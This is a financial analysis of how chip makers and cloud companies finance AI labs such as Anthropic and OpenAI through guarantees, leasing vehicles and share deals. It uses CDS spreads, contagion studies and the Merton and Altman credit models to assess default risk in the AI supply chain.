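Suppose a neocloud borrows 100 to buy chips, and the chip maker guarantees the loan. The neocloud has a 10% chance of defaulting within a year. If it defaults, the lender would recover 40 by selling the chips, and the guarantee covers the other 60. The chip maker has a 2% chance of being unable to pay. If the two failures are independent, the probability of both is 0.10 × 0.02, or 0.2%, and the lender's expected loss is 0.002 × 60 = 0.12.

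Now suppose the chip maker would fail only in a severe AI slump that also brought down the neocloud. Its chance of failing is still 2%, but the years in which the lender needs the guarantee and finds it worthless rise from 0.2% to 2% of all years. The expected loss is 0.02 × 60 = 1.2, ten times as high as before. If the slump also halved the resale value of the chips to 20, the expected loss would be 1.6.

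Even this flawed guarantee is valuable, because without it the lender's expected loss would be at least 6.

The chip maker also has wrong-way risk, because it would have to pay the neocloud's lenders just as it lost the neocloud's orders, and perhaps those of many other customers.

### Google's, Amazon's and Broadcom's money for Anthropic

Some of Anthropic's financing also becomes harder to get when Anthropic needs it most. Zinner reports that Google bought about $10 billion of non-voting shares under a March 2026 agreement and promised up to $20 billion more, which Anthropic can request until December 2030. Access depends on conditions in computing contracts with other companies and on revenue targets. If Anthropic misses a target, Google can defer the part tied to revenue. Anthropic says it has historically exceeded these targets, and it had drawn none of the $20 billion by June 30. The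 $20 billion commitment shrinks by up to $10 billion if Google uses its option to buy shares alongside the public offering.

Under an April agreement, Amazon bought about $5 billion of Anthropic shares and promised up to $15 billion more, in steps of $5 billion, as Anthropic meets milestones for computing capacity. Rijo found that the capacity figures are blacked out in the public version of the contract. If late deliveries can delay a milestone, Anthropic could run short of computing power and money at the same time.

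Amazon also holds $6.2 billion of older interest-free loans to Anthropic that have not converted into shares because of a 12% cap on its ownership. When these loans fall due, Amazon can deduct them from money it owes Anthropic under some of their commercial agreements. This gives Amazon more protection than an ordinary unsecured loan would.

Broadcom's $42 billion facility, which lets Anthropic pay chip rent with notes, is more expensive. The notes carry 9% interest, or 13% if Anthropic issues them during what the contract calls a "Breach Period". Anthropic adds the interest to the debt each quarter instead of paying it in cash. Over five years, $1 billion of notes would grow to about $1.56 billion at 9% and $1.90 billion at 13%.

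Anthropic can't draw the notes as cash, so it couldn't use them to pay salaries or other suppliers. KSL's *Exclusive-Broadcom to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion to lease its chips* describes a warning in the prospectus that certain defaults could make much of the lease due immediately and also limit Anthropic's use of the notes to pay it. These terms protect Broadcom from lending more to a failing customer, but they give Anthropic little protection if it runs short of money.

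### Vehicles that buy chips and lease them

Outside lenders provide most of the money for some of Anthropic's chips. Epoch AI describes a special purpose vehicle, AI XPV Platform, to which lenders have committed $34.5 billion. It buys more than a gigawatt of TPU systems and leases them to Anthropic for five years, and the rent repays the debt. The lenders release the money in about 16 stages as the equipment arrives, and are due to have paid out around $24 billion by summer 2027.

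Of the total, $30 billion is senior debt, which the vehicle repays first, and $4.5 billion is junior debt. If Anthropic defaults, Broadcom can take over the lease or arrange a sale of the equipment. It then covers any remaining shortfall on the senior debt, up to $29 billion. Cape Fear Advisors found this limit in Broadcom's June quarterly report and cites it in *Anthropic, the financing before the filing*.

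Suppose Anthropic defaulted with $24 billion of senior debt and all the junior debt outstanding. Broadcom would owe $6 billion if the equipment sold for $18 billion, or $16 billion if it sold for only $8 billion in a slump. The junior lenders would get nothing in either case. Broadcom would also lose the company it expects to be its largest computing customer in 2027.

A larger vehicle followed in October. In Broadcom's *Bank of America, Blackstone, Citi and Morgan Stanley Announce Landmark $63 Billion* (2026), the lenders commit to finance Broadcom equipment for Anthropic, with deliveries starting in 2027. Broadcom supports the equipment's resale value up to the amount of the first-lien debt, which has first claim on the equipment. If that debt makes up the same share of the total as the senior debt did in the earlier vehicle, Broadcom's support would cover about $55 billion.

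Google plays a similar role for the buildings. Epoch AI counts five data-centre projects, with $15.2 billion of debt, that the developer Fluidstack will rent for Anthropic's use. Google has agreed to cover part of the lenders' losses if Fluidstack stops paying rent. At one site, Lake Mariner in New York, Google can either pay the missed rent and take over the lease, or make a payment towards the debt. In return, Google received rights to buy shares in the site's developer, TeraWulf. If Anthropic failed and Fluidstack couldn't find another tenant, Google might have to pay for the buildings while losing money on its Anthropic shares and cloud contract.

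### Nvidia, AMD and the companies around OpenAI

Nvidia has taken on the largest guarantees disclosed so far. They could reach $118 billion, including up to $105 billion for data-centre construction connected with OpenAI, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Had Made No Guarantee Payments as of Oct. 25* (2026). The guarantees take effect gradually as the projects are built, so $118 billion is the most Nvidia could owe, not its current debt. It had paid nothing under them by 25 October.

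Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion in that quarter, so it could probably pay even a large claim at present. But 89% of the ceiling relates to OpenAI's projects, and trouble at OpenAI would probably reduce Nvidia's sales too.

In September 2025 Nvidia signed a letter of intent to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI as OpenAI installed 10 gigawatts of Nvidia systems. According to press reports, the companies never turned that letter into a binding contract, and in February 2026 Nvidia agreed to invest $30 billion in an OpenAI funding round instead.

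Nvidia supports neoclouds as well. In September 2025, CoreWeave disclosed that Nvidia had agreed to buy CoreWeave's unsold capacity until April 2032, under an order initially worth $6.3 billion. In January 2026, Nvidia bought $2 billion of CoreWeave's shares. The promise to buy unsold capacity is valuable to CoreWeave's lenders, but Nvidia would have to honour it when demand for its own chips was weak.

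AMD's deal with OpenAI instead lets the customer acquire a stake in the supplier. OpenAI holds warrants to buy up to 160 million AMD shares, about 10% of the company, for one cent each. It earns the shares in stages as it installs up to 6 gigawatts of AMD chips, provided AMD's share price also reaches rising targets. The warrants work like a discount on the chips, but the discount shrinks or disappears if AI shares fall.

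These arrangements are at very different stages:

| Arrangement | Already paid or committed | Still to come | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google and Anthropic | About $10 billion paid for shares | Up to $20 billion, undrawn at June 30 | Revenue targets and computing contracts |
| Amazon and Anthropic | About $5 billion paid for shares in 2026, plus $6.2 billion of older loans | Up to $15 billion | Milestones for computing capacity |
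| Broadcom's notes | Facility signed; Anthropic expected to issue no notes before going public | Up to $42 billion | Only for chip rent, with limits after some defaults |
| AI XPV Platform | Lenders have committed $34.5 billion | Money released in stages | Delivery of equipment |
| October leasing vehicle | Lenders have committed financing for a $63 billion transaction | Deliveries from 2027 | Delivery of equipment |
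| Nvidia's guarantees | No payments by October 25 | Up to $118 billion | Construction, then a default or other claim |
| AMD's warrants | Signed in October 2025 | Up to 160 million shares | Chips installed and AMD's share price |
| Nvidia's $100 billion plan for OpenAI | Announced only | Replaced by a $30 billion investment, according to press reports | None in force |

Adding up the amounts in the table would be misleading because a guarantee may never cost anything, and Broadcom's notes and the October vehicle may help finance some of the same equipment.

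### Why a supplier can be a good lender

A supplier often knows more about a customer than a bank does, because it sees orders and late payments as they happen. It can also stop deliveries, and it knows who might buy repossessed equipment. *Trade Credit* (Petersen and Rajan, 1997) found evidence that American suppliers used these advantages to lend to small businesses that had trouble borrowing from banks. Broadcom has similar advantages with TPU systems, although few companies other than Google and its customers are ready to use those systems.

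Suppliers can also help customers through a credit shortage. *Firms as Liquidity Providers* (Garcia-Appendini and Montoriol-Garriga, 2013) found that American companies that entered the 2007–2008 financial crisis with plenty of cash gave their customers more credit, and later performed better than companies with little cash. This is encouraging for labs that depend on Google or Nvidia, but less so for customers of a supplier that has to borrow the money it lends.

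High profit margins make such support cheaper than it looks. Suppose a chip maker spends 30 to make chips and sells them for 100 to a neocloud, which borrows the full price under the chip maker's guarantee. If the neocloud defaults before repaying anything and the chips resell for 40, the chip maker owes the lender the remaining 60. It still keeps 10 of the 70 it earned on the sale. The calculation is less favourable when a guarantee covers land and buildings, on which the chip maker earns no margin.

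Guarantees also lower the cost of building. The larger part of AI XPV Platform's senior debt pays 5.75%, compared with 8.5% for the junior debt, which lacks Broadcom's support. On $24 billion, the difference is $660 million a year in interest. Epoch AI cautions that the guarantee is worth at most this much, since the senior lenders are also repaid first. But the junior loans are evidence that some investors would lend against Anthropic's promise and the equipment alone.

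The danger is that a supplier has a motive to ignore what it knows about a customer, because a guarantee can produce a sale this quarter while any loss may come years later. A guarantee can also lead a customer to order more than it could finance alone, which makes demand look stronger to everyone else. Competition between suppliers adds to the pressure. The analyst Jay Goldberg told Reuters that Nvidia was using a "massive amount of its balance sheet" and that Broadcom was having to follow.

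### Lucent, Nortel and Winstar

Telecom equipment makers did much the same around 2000, when they competed to lend new telephone and internet companies the money to build networks. Lucent, the largest American manufacturer, had committed about $8.1 billion in loans and guarantees to its customers in 2000, and its Canadian rival Nortel about $3 billion.

When investors stopped funding the new companies, many failed at nearly the same time. Lucent set aside roughly $3.5 billion for bad debts and customer loans over the next two years, but it lost far more in sales. Excluding businesses it had spun off, its annual revenue fell from about $29 billion in 2000 to $12 billion in 2002, while Nortel's fell from about $30 billion to less than $11 billion. Lucent survived until its 2006 merger with Alcatel, and Nortel went bankrupt in 2009 after further losses and an accounting scandal.

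In 1998 Lucent agreed to lend up to $2 billion to Winstar, which provided wireless internet connections to office buildings, to build a network largely with Lucent's equipment and services. By early 2001 Lucent was short of cash, and it refused a further loan that Winstar was counting on. Winstar missed interest payments and filed for bankruptcy that April, owing Lucent more than $700 million. Winstar's main business later sold for about $42.5 million.

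The courts found that Lucent had used its power as a lender to make Winstar buy equipment before Winstar needed it, which helped Lucent meet its sales targets. They treated Lucent as an insider and ordered it to return a $188 million loan repayment, plus interest. A supplier that finances a customer and also controls that customer's purchases may therefore recover less than its contract suggests if the customer goes bankrupt.

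Nvidia's guarantees are about as large relative to sales as Lucent's commitments were. The $118 billion ceiling is about 25% of Nvidia's annualized revenue for the latest quarter, and Lucent's $8.1 billion was about 28% of its revenue in 2000. If Nvidia's experience resembled Lucent's, lost sales would again be a greater danger than the guarantees. If its revenue halved, Nvidia would lose about $230 billion a year in sales, nearly twice the most it could owe under the guarantees.

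But Nvidia is much more profitable than Lucent was, and the leading labs are much stronger than Winstar. Winstar's revenue was about $760 million in 2000, while Anthropic's was $17.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, as Rijo reports. Telecom companies also left most of their new fibre unused, whereas Anthropic says it doesn't have enough computing power to meet demand. A failure like Winstar's therefore seems more likely at a small neocloud than at a leading lab, unless demand for AI falls sharply.

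The AI arrangements are riskier in two respects. First, Lucent lent to many customers, while most of Nvidia's guarantees relate to OpenAI and Broadcom's largest guarantees relate to Anthropic. Second, the assets lose value faster. Unused fibre could still carry traffic a decade later, when demand had caught up, but an accelerator left idle for even three years would be worth little.

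## What debt prices show, and whether they show contagion

Investors trade the debt of several large companies in the AI supply chain every day. In autumn 2026, the cost of insuring this debt rose to record levels for nearly all of them. Trouble may have been spreading from one company to another, or the same bad news may have affected them all at once.

### From a CDS spread to a chance of default

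Dividing a CDS spread by the loss given default gives a rough yearly default rate, λ. A constant rate then gives the chance of default over several years:

λ = spread ÷ (1 − share recovered)

chance of default within t years = 1 − e^(−λt)

CoreWeave's five-year CDS spread reached 1,314 basis points on November 25, according to *CoreWeave (NASDAQ: CRWV) Credit Default Swaps Signal 68% Default Risk* (Prior, 2026). Traders usually assume that unsecured creditors recover 40% of what they are owed. With that assumption, the spread implies a default rate of 0.1314 ÷ 0.60, or 21.9% a year, and about a 67% chance of default within five years. Prior's 68% figure probably comes from a slightly more detailed version of the same calculation.

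If creditors recovered only 20%, the same spread would imply a default rate of 16.4% a year and a 56% chance of default within five years. For a given spread, a lower recovery implies a lower default rate because the seller of insurance loses more on each default, so fewer defaults justify the premium.

A recovery below 40% is plausible for CoreWeave because the CDS covers unsecured debt, and CoreWeave has pledged many of its chips and customer contracts to other lenders, who would get paid first. Prior reports that banks planned to market a $4.5 billion loan, secured on GPUs and a contract with Meta, at a yield of 7% to 7.5%. CoreWeave's bonds due in 2031 yielded about 18%. Part of this gap reflects Meta's ability to pay, and part reflects the secured lenders' better chance of recovering their money.

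The spread is also uncertain. Li (2026) of the Chinese news service Cailianshe cites an ICE Data Services quote of up to 1,534 basis points on the same day, which would imply a 72% chance of default within five years, assuming 40% recovery. ICE's quote was up 209 basis points from 1,325 that day, so the figure of 1,314 may be an earlier quote or come from another data provider. Reuters' *Cost of AI default insurance spikes as data centre confidence wobbles* (2026) had already put the spread above 1,000 basis points in mid-October.

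### Why the real chance of default is lower

Anyone who sells default insurance on CoreWeave is likely to take losses at the same time as other AI investments are doing badly. Sellers charge extra for that risk, and the formula wrongly counts the extra charge as a higher chance of default. Suppose a company's true default rate is 10% a year and creditors lose 60% of what they are owed in a default. The expected loss is 600 basis points a year. If sellers charge another 300 for the risk, the spread is 900, and the formula divides that by 60% to give a default rate of 15%.

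*Bond Prices, Default Probabilities and Risk Premiums* (Hull, Predescu and White, 2005) compares yields on American bonds with Moody's records of defaults. The default rate implied by prices was about five times the historical rate for bonds rated Baa, the lowest investment-grade category, but only about 1.3 times the historical rate for the riskiest bonds.

Oracle's spread of 385 basis points on December 4 implies a 27% chance of default within five years. If the ratio of implied to actual default rates were still five, the real chance would be about 6%. For CoreWeave, a ratio of 1.3 would lower the chance only from 67% to 57%. These are rough estimates because the ratios come from other companies and earlier decades, but compensation for bearing risk could plausibly explain most of Oracle's spread and probably not most of CoreWeave's. The gap is wider for Nvidia, whose spread of about 145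 basis points implies an 11% chance of default within five years, while fewer than 1% of companies with its AA rating have historically defaulted in that time.

Oracle's CDS spread may also be high because investors buy Oracle CDS to insure against a broader AI slump. Treasury & Risk's *Boom in Oracle CDS market shows investors want hedge against AI crash* (2025) described Oracle's CDS as the market's preferred way to hedge or bet against the AI boom, with about $5 billion traded in seven weeks. Heavy demand for this insurance can raise its price without any new information about Oracle.

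### The price record up to early December

Lenders were fairly relaxed in the first half of 2026. In early March, S&P Global Market Intelligence (2026) found that CDS spreads for technology companies rated BB and BBB were close to their lowest in ten years. In June, the data-centre developer Applied Digital borrowed $1.59 billion at 7% for a site that CoreWeave will use, compared with the 10% it had paid the previous November (Stan, 2026, *CoreWeave borrowing costs drop from 10% to 7% in six months*).

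Oracle's spread had already risen by then, and it climbed much faster in the autumn. The last column assumes 40% recovery and includes the pay for risk:

| Date | Oracle's five-year CDS spread, in basis points | Implied chance of default within five years |
|---|---|---|
| November 19, 2025 | 111 | 9% |
| March 27, 2026 | 198 | 15% |
| Mid-July 2026 | 198 | 15% |
| October 14, 2026 | 288 | 21% |
| November 24, 2026 | 356 | 26% |
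| December 4, 2026 | 385 | 27% |

The July figure was a record by a tiny margin. According to Zhao (2026) of Wallstreetcn, it came shortly after S&P downgraded Oracle and on the day that the release of Kimi K3, a Chinese AI model, pushed down technology shares. Axios' *The growing jitters over hyperscaler debt* (2026) reported that traders were trying to work out whether cheap Chinese models would make computing capacity less profitable.

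On September 24, news broke of Oracle's force majeure notice for its New Mexico data centre, the project with the $18 billion loan. Peck reported that notes financing data centres where Oracle would be a tenant fell in price that morning and partly recovered by evening. Oracle's bonds due in 2055 were trading at 77 cents on the dollar.

The price of CoreWeave's debt fell sharply in mid-October. On October 13 its 2031 bonds yielded 9.68 percentage points more than US government debt, and the next day some traded at a gap of more than ten points, the level at which investors start to call a bond distressed. Cape Fear Advisors cite reports that investors thought CoreWeave could no longer issue unsecured bonds, although it could still borrow against customer contracts. CoreWeave's CDS spread peaked above 1,140 basis points before falling to about 1,038 (Owen 2026, *What CoreWeave's CDS spike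 means for AI debt*).

Spreads also rose for several companies other than CoreWeave. Reuters reported that the spread for SoftBank, a large investor in OpenAI, rose by 24 basis points in a day to 424, while Oracle's rose by 26. Spreads for Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Nvidia also reached record highs, though at much lower levels. The price history for Meta and Nvidia covers only about a year, because active markets in their CDS first appeared in late 2025, according to the trade magazine IFR.

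CoreWeave had plenty of orders. Prior reports that its third-quarter revenue grew 168% from a year earlier to $3.66 billion and that its backlog reached $132.5 billion. But interest took $846 million, or 23% of revenue, and the company lost $709 million. Some of the backlog depends on CoreWeave delivering capacity it doesn't yet have, according to EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Shares Fall 25% While Credit Swaps Top 1,000 Basis Points* (2026). If lenders refused to finance that capacity, CoreWeave would lose revenue it expects to use to repay them.

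By November 6, CoreWeave's 2032 bonds yielded more than 16%. In *What CoreWeave's 16% bond yield says about AI debt*, Owen (2026) relays a CNBC report that linked the rise to new political obstacles to building data centres.

Spreads rose again around November 24 and 25, when Alphabet, SpaceX and Nvidia joined CoreWeave and Oracle in reaching record highs. Nvidia's shares had jumped by more than 30% on November 23 after its board reappointed Jensen Huang as chief executive, but its CDS spread kept rising. Li reports that S&P put Nvidia's rating on watch for a possible downgrade because the episode had exposed weaknesses in how the board runs the company.

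On December 4 Oracle's spread rose another 21 basis points and its shares fell 7.8%. A report that OpenAI had missed its fourth-quarter revenue goal by nearly 20% triggered the moves, according to BriefTea's *Oracle debt insurance hits record high as shares slide*, which summarises a Reuters story.

### Why spreads can rise together without contagion

At least three common shocks could raise spreads throughout the chain. Weaker demand for AI would reduce what labs can pay and what every cloud company can charge. Higher interest rates would make debt more expensive to refinance. CoreWeave had $35.6 billion of debt at the end of June, according to EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Bond Yields Rise to About 15% Amid AI Financing Scrutiny* (2026). An extra percentage point of interest on all of it would cost $356 million a year. Falling chip rental prices would reduce neoclouds' income and the value of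 the chips they have pledged to lenders.

The July record is a good example of a common shock. A new Chinese model could make investors doubt the profits of all companies that rent out computing power, even if none of their customers had missed a payment.

Spreads also tend to become more correlated in turbulent periods, which can look like contagion even when the links between companies haven't changed. Forbes and Rigobon (2002) explained why in *No Contagion, Only Interdependence*, a study of stock-market crises. Suppose one company's spread depends partly on a common shock and partly on its own news, and ρ is its correlation with that shock in calm times. If the variance of the shock grows by a proportion δ and nothing else changes, the correlation becomes:

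new correlation = ρ × √((1 + δ) ÷ (1 + δρ²))

If the correlation is 0.30 in calm times and the variance of the shock quadruples (δ = 3), the correlation rises to 0.53. After correcting for this effect, Forbes and Rigobon found almost no evidence of contagion between national stock markets in the crises they studied, including the 1987 crash and the 1997 Asian crisis.

### What studies of past defaults found

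Corporate defaults cluster in time, and economists disagree about how much of the clustering is due to contagion. In *Common Failings* (2007), Das, Duffie, Kapadia and Saita examined 495 defaults by American companies between 1979 and 2004. They estimated each company's default rate from its debts, its share price, interest rates and the stock market. They then divided the 25 years into periods of unequal length, each with the same expected number of defaults.

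If the visible factors explained all of the clustering, the number of defaults in these periods would follow a Poisson distribution, in which the variance equals the average. With eight expected defaults per period, for example, the standard deviation would be √8, or about 2.8. The actual defaults were more clustered than this. The test couldn't show why, because contagion and a missing common factor would both produce extra clustering.

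*Frailty Correlated Default* (Duffie, Eckner, Horel and Saita, 2009) then found strong evidence, in similar data, of a hidden factor that raised or lowered many companies' default rates together. A bank that ignored it could underestimate extreme losses on its loans tenfold. The useful life of accelerators could be such a factor in the AI supply chain. If chips wear out or become obsolete sooner than cloud companies assume in their accounts, all of these companies are weaker than they look, and their defaults could cluster without one causing another.

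Lando and Nielsen (2010), in *Correlation in Corporate Defaults*, repeated the test of Das and colleagues on defaults recorded by Moody's between 1982 and 2006. They estimated default rates from a different set of company and economic data, and the excess clustering was no longer statistically significant. They also pointed out that the test can miss contagion. If one company's default lowers another's share price, the second company's estimated default rate rises, so its later default appears expected. Lando and Nielsen ran further tests for this kind of contagion and found no evidence of it.

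*Exploring the Sources of Default Clustering* (Azizpour, Giesecke and Schwenkler, 2018) reached the opposite conclusion with American defaults from 1970 to 2012. Its model allows for all three explanations at once:

default rate = visible factors + hidden factor + Σ (jump caused by each past default × e^(−κ × years since that default))

The last term adds a jump after each default, and the jump then fades at rate κ. Azizpour and colleagues found that this term was still needed after they accounted for visible and hidden common factors.

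Suppose, for illustration, that each default initially raises the default rate by one a year and that κ is 2.5, so half the effect is gone after about three months. Each default then directly causes 1 ÷ 2.5 = 0.4 others on average. Those cause 0.16 more, and so on, for a total of about 0.67 extra defaults.

Of these four studies, the one by Azizpour and colleagues provides the best evidence that contagion adds to default waves, because it covers the longest period and tests the explanations against one another. But it counts defaults across the whole economy, so it can't identify which contract or loan spread the distress. The last term could also reflect changes in investors' beliefs. For example, if a large neocloud defaulted and lenders concluded that GPUs were poor collateral, they might stop lending to neoclouds with no connection to it.

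### When a rival's bankruptcy helps

A default can also make other companies safer. *Contagion and Competitive Intra-Industry Effects of Bankruptcy Announcements* (Lang and Stulz, 1992) covers 59 large American bankruptcies between 1970 and 1989. Competitors' shares fell by 1% on average when a company announced its bankruptcy. The fall was larger in industries with a lot of debt and in industries where companies' shares usually moved together. In concentrated industries with little debt, competitors' shares rose, most likely because investors expected them to win the failed company's customers.

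Neoclouds resemble the first group, so CoreWeave's failure would probably hurt the others. Microsoft, Amazon and Google are closer to the second group and could gain customers. The leading labs also compete in a concentrated market, so Anthropic could gain from OpenAI's failure unless falling demand had caused it.

*Good and Bad Credit Contagion* (Jorion and Zhang, 2007) found that competitors' CDS spreads usually rose when a company filed for Chapter 11 to reorganise, but fell when a company filed for Chapter 7 and closed down. A company that reorganises can return with less debt and undercut its rivals, while one that closes leaves its customers to them. A bankrupt neocloud's machines would probably keep running, so its rivals would still face the same competing capacity, perhaps at lower prices.

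### A test that could separate the two

The most direct test is to compare companies that have a contract with the distressed firm and similar companies that don't:

effect of the contract = average rise in spreads with a contract − average rise in spreads without one

Suppose bad news about a lab raises spreads by 40 basis points at cloud providers that supply it and by 15 at similar providers that don't. The common shock accounts for 15 points, and the contract accounts for the other 25. If the contract has this effect, spreads should also rise more at providers that depend on the lab for a larger share of their revenue.

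Credit spreads usually rise more for companies with weak credit after any bad news about AI, so the comparison has to allow for this. If Oracle's spread normally rises twice as much as the average for AI companies, a 40-point rise on a day when the average rise is 20 points is not evidence of contagion.

The test is hard to run on the AI supply chain because there are few companies to compare. Microsoft, Amazon, Oracle and CoreWeave all sell computing power to OpenAI, and many smaller neoclouds have no traded CDS. A researcher could enlarge the sample by adding bonds and shares, as the earlier studies of bankrupt companies' suppliers and creditors did.

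The best events for the test would reveal little about demand for AI. OpenAI's missed revenue goal is a poor choice, because it suggested both that OpenAI might have trouble paying Oracle and that people were spending less on AI than expected. Oracle's spread could have risen for either reason.

The New Mexico notice is a better choice, since the delays came largely from local opposition and a state official's decision. Prices also fell for notes on other data centres with Oracle as a tenant, which suggests that investors were worried about Oracle's promises to pay rent. To confirm this, a researcher would have to check whether notes for similar data centres with other tenants fell less that day. The notice may also have revealed that Oracle was short of cash, but the trouble would still have passed from a tenant to its landlords.

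The autumn prices therefore fit a mixture of common shocks and contagion. The common shocks are easier to see, because spreads rose at companies with very different contracts and finances. By November 25 the spread on an index of investment-grade American companies had also reached its highest level since March 31, according to Li, so some of the pressure may have come from outside the AI industry.

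### Assessments by central banks and the IMF

In January 2026, Aldasoro and colleagues at the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) found that private credit funds charged AI companies about the same spreads as other borrowers, even though share prices reflected expectations of exceptional growth. They concluded that either lenders were underestimating the risk or shareholders were expecting too much. CDS spreads have risen since then, which suggests that lenders had been underestimating the risk, although CDS and private loans are different markets. Aldasoro and colleagues also projected that private credit to AI companies could grow to between $300 billion and $600 billion by 2030.

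The Bank of England has put more emphasis on debt and the links between AI companies. In December 2025 it cited estimates that spending on AI infrastructure could exceed $5 trillion over five years, with about half coming from outside investors and lenders, mostly as debt. It warned that a fall in the value of AI companies could therefore cause losses on loans as well as shares. In November 2026 it also warned about "circular" financing, through which one company's trouble could weaken its customers and investors. The Bank estimates that hyperscalers have more than $4 trillion in payment obligations, but this figure does not measure how much lenders would lose in a slump.

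*The AI Resilience Gap* (Shelby, 2026) reports that in April 2025 the Bank's Financial Policy Committee also identified the financial industry's dependence on a few suppliers of AI models and infrastructure as a possible systemic risk. If one of these suppliers stopped working, many banks could lose the same service at once, even if they had never lent it money.

The International Monetary Fund estimated in January 2026 that a moderate fall in AI share prices, combined with tighter credit, would reduce global economic growth by about 0.4 percentage points. Households would become poorer and spend less, while companies would find it harder to raise money and would cut investment. The scenario begins with a common shock to AI shares, so the estimate doesn't show how much worse the damage would be if one company's default then caused others.

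## How far corporate credit models apply to AI developers

No credit default swaps appear to trade on the debt of OpenAI or Anthropic, so analysts can't infer either lab's chance of default from a market price. They could instead use a model based on the history of other companies. *Forecasting Default with the Merton Model* (Bharath and Shumway, 2006) distinguishes structural models from classification models and hazard models. Structural models compare a company's assets with its debts, classification models score its accounts, and hazard models estimate the chance that a company that has survived so far will fail in the next year.

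### Default when assets fall below debts

In *On the Pricing of Corporate Debt* (1974), the economist Robert Merton treated a company's shares as an option on its assets. Suppose a company owes its lenders 100 in five years and nothing before then. If its assets are worth 160 on that day, the shareholders repay the lenders and keep 60. If the assets are worth only 70, the shareholders walk away and the lenders take the 70. The shares pay the same as a right to buy the assets for 100 in five years, so the standard option-pricing formula gives their value:

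E = V × N(d₁) − D × e^(−rT) × N(d₂)

d₂ = [ln(V ÷ D) + (r − σ²/2) × T] ÷ (σ√T), and d₁ = d₂ + σ√T

chance of default = N(−d₂)

Here E is the market value of the shares, V the value of the assets, D the debt, T the number of years until it falls due and r the interest rate on safe bonds. The volatility σ is the standard deviation of the assets' yearly percentage change. N(x) is the chance that a normally distributed variable with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 falls below x. The distance to default, d₂, is how many standard deviations the assets would have to fall below their expected level to be worth less than the debt.

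Analysts can't directly observe a firm's asset value (V) or asset volatility (σ), so they infer both from the firm's share price and its volatility. Merton derived the formula from theory, without fitting it to data on defaults. It assumes that all the debt falls due on one day and that asset values never jump.

The software company KMV turned the model into a commercial product in the late 1980s, and Moody's bought KMV in 2002 for $210 million. KMV replaced the normal distribution with historical default rates for companies at each distance from default. It also counted only half of a company's long-term debt, because companies seldom default on debt that isn't due yet.

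Bharath and Shumway (2008), in *Forecasting Default with the Merton Distance to Default Model*, tested Merton's model on American companies against a simpler "naïve" version, which estimates the value of a company's assets as the value of its shares plus the face value of its debt, and sets the volatility by a rule of thumb. The naïve version predicted defaults slightly better than the full model. Bharath and Shumway concluded that the form of Merton's equation is useful, but that the probability it produces leaves out information that other variables contain.

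The model seems better at ranking companies and following trends than at estimating a single company's chance of default. The Reserve Bank of Australia's *Default Risk Among Australian Listed Corporations* (2015) reports that the bank's version broadly matched the rise and fall in corporate failures, and that the bank would use it mainly to assess the corporate sector as a whole.

### Merton's formula applied to Anthropic

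Anthropic's shares have traded only since November 19, 2026. At the offering price of $83 a share, the company was worth about $1.5 trillion (EconoTimes, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion*). The shares closed 17% higher on the first day (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*), which made the equity worth about $1.75 trillion.

The debt is much harder to define. Leaving out the conditional and terminable contracts, the commitments in Anthropic's November 2 filing come to about $680 billion. Suppose Anthropic owed all of this in five years, with an interest rate of 4% and an asset volatility of 50%. With the naïve shortcut, the assets are worth 1,750 + 680 = $2,430 billion:

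d₂ = [ln(2,430 ÷ 680) + (0.04 − 0.125) × 5] ÷ (0.5 × √5) = 0.76

chance of default = N(−0.76) = 22%

At 70% volatility, the result is 44%. Solving Merton's equation properly gives slightly higher figures, about 25% and 47%, because a promise to pay $680 billion in five years is worth less than $680 billion today.

The table repeats the shortcut with smaller debts. The middle row uses the payments Anthropic expects to make before the end of 2030, some of which are conditional. The last row leaves out the commitments and counts only Amazon's older loans of $6.2 billion:

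| What counts as debt | Result with 50% volatility | Result with 70% volatility |
|---|---|---|
| $680 billion of unconditional commitments | 22% | 44% |
| $450 billion of payments before 2031 | 15% | 36% |
| $6.2 billion of loans | Almost 0% | 0.2% |

None of these is an estimate of Anthropic's chance of default. The first row treats future purchases as money Anthropic has already borrowed. An ordinary borrower already has the loan and must repay it whatever happens, but Anthropic pays the cloud companies only as they deliver capacity, as Sean points out, and it can use that capacity to earn revenue. The payments also run to 2045, so Anthropic never has to pay the $680 billion all at once. But the formula's single due date could also understate the risk, because a lab could run out of cash in the second year of a contract and recover by the fifth.

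Leaving the commitments out of the model is no better, because Anthropic owes the take-or-pay minimums whatever its income. Kahn reports that, as of June, Anthropic had about $10.8 billion of contracted revenue still to earn, or roughly 1% of what it has committed to spend.

The volatility is also a guess, because analysts normally estimate it from about a year of daily share prices, and Anthropic had traded for only 11 days by December 4. EconoTimes reports that its shares rose from roughly $82 to more than $110 in one week around their inclusion in a stock index. If that were a typical week, the shares' annual volatility would be above 200%. With the full commitments and 50% asset volatility, that rise lowers the calculated chance of default from 26% to 20%, although Anthropic's bills hadn't changed.

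Merton's formula also assumes that assets grow at the risk-free interest rate, so the default probability it gives is too high, for much the same reason that CDS-implied probabilities are. If Anthropic's assets grew by an average of 10% a year, its estimated default probability would fall from 22% to 15%.

### Scores based on company accounts

A lender to a private company usually has its accounts but no share price. Edward Altman's Z-score (1968) was an early method of predicting bankruptcy from accounts. Altman compared 33 bankrupt American manufacturers with 33 that had survived, and found the weighted combination of ratios that best separated the two groups. The score classified 95% of the companies correctly using accounts for the year before bankruptcy, but only 72% using accounts from a year earlier.

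Altman later adapted the score for private companies and for companies outside manufacturing. This version, called Z″, is:

Z″ = 6.56 × (working capital ÷ assets) + 3.26 × (retained earnings ÷ assets) + 6.72 × (operating profit ÷ assets) + 1.05 × (book equity ÷ liabilities)

Working capital is a company's cash and other short-term assets minus its short-term debts. Retained earnings are its total past profits and losses, less dividends. A score above 2.6 suggests that the company is safe, and one below 1.1 suggests distress.

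The Z″ score is a poor fit for a company that raises money to fund its losses, as a hypothetical lab shows. The lab has assets of 200, liabilities of 60, working capital of 120 and past losses of 100, and it loses 50 a year. Its Z″ is 3.1, in the safe zone. A year later it has spent another 50, and its score is −0.9, in the distress zone. If it then sells 100 of new shares, the score rises to 4.5. The lab's business may have been the same throughout, and the score mostly measures how recently it raised money.

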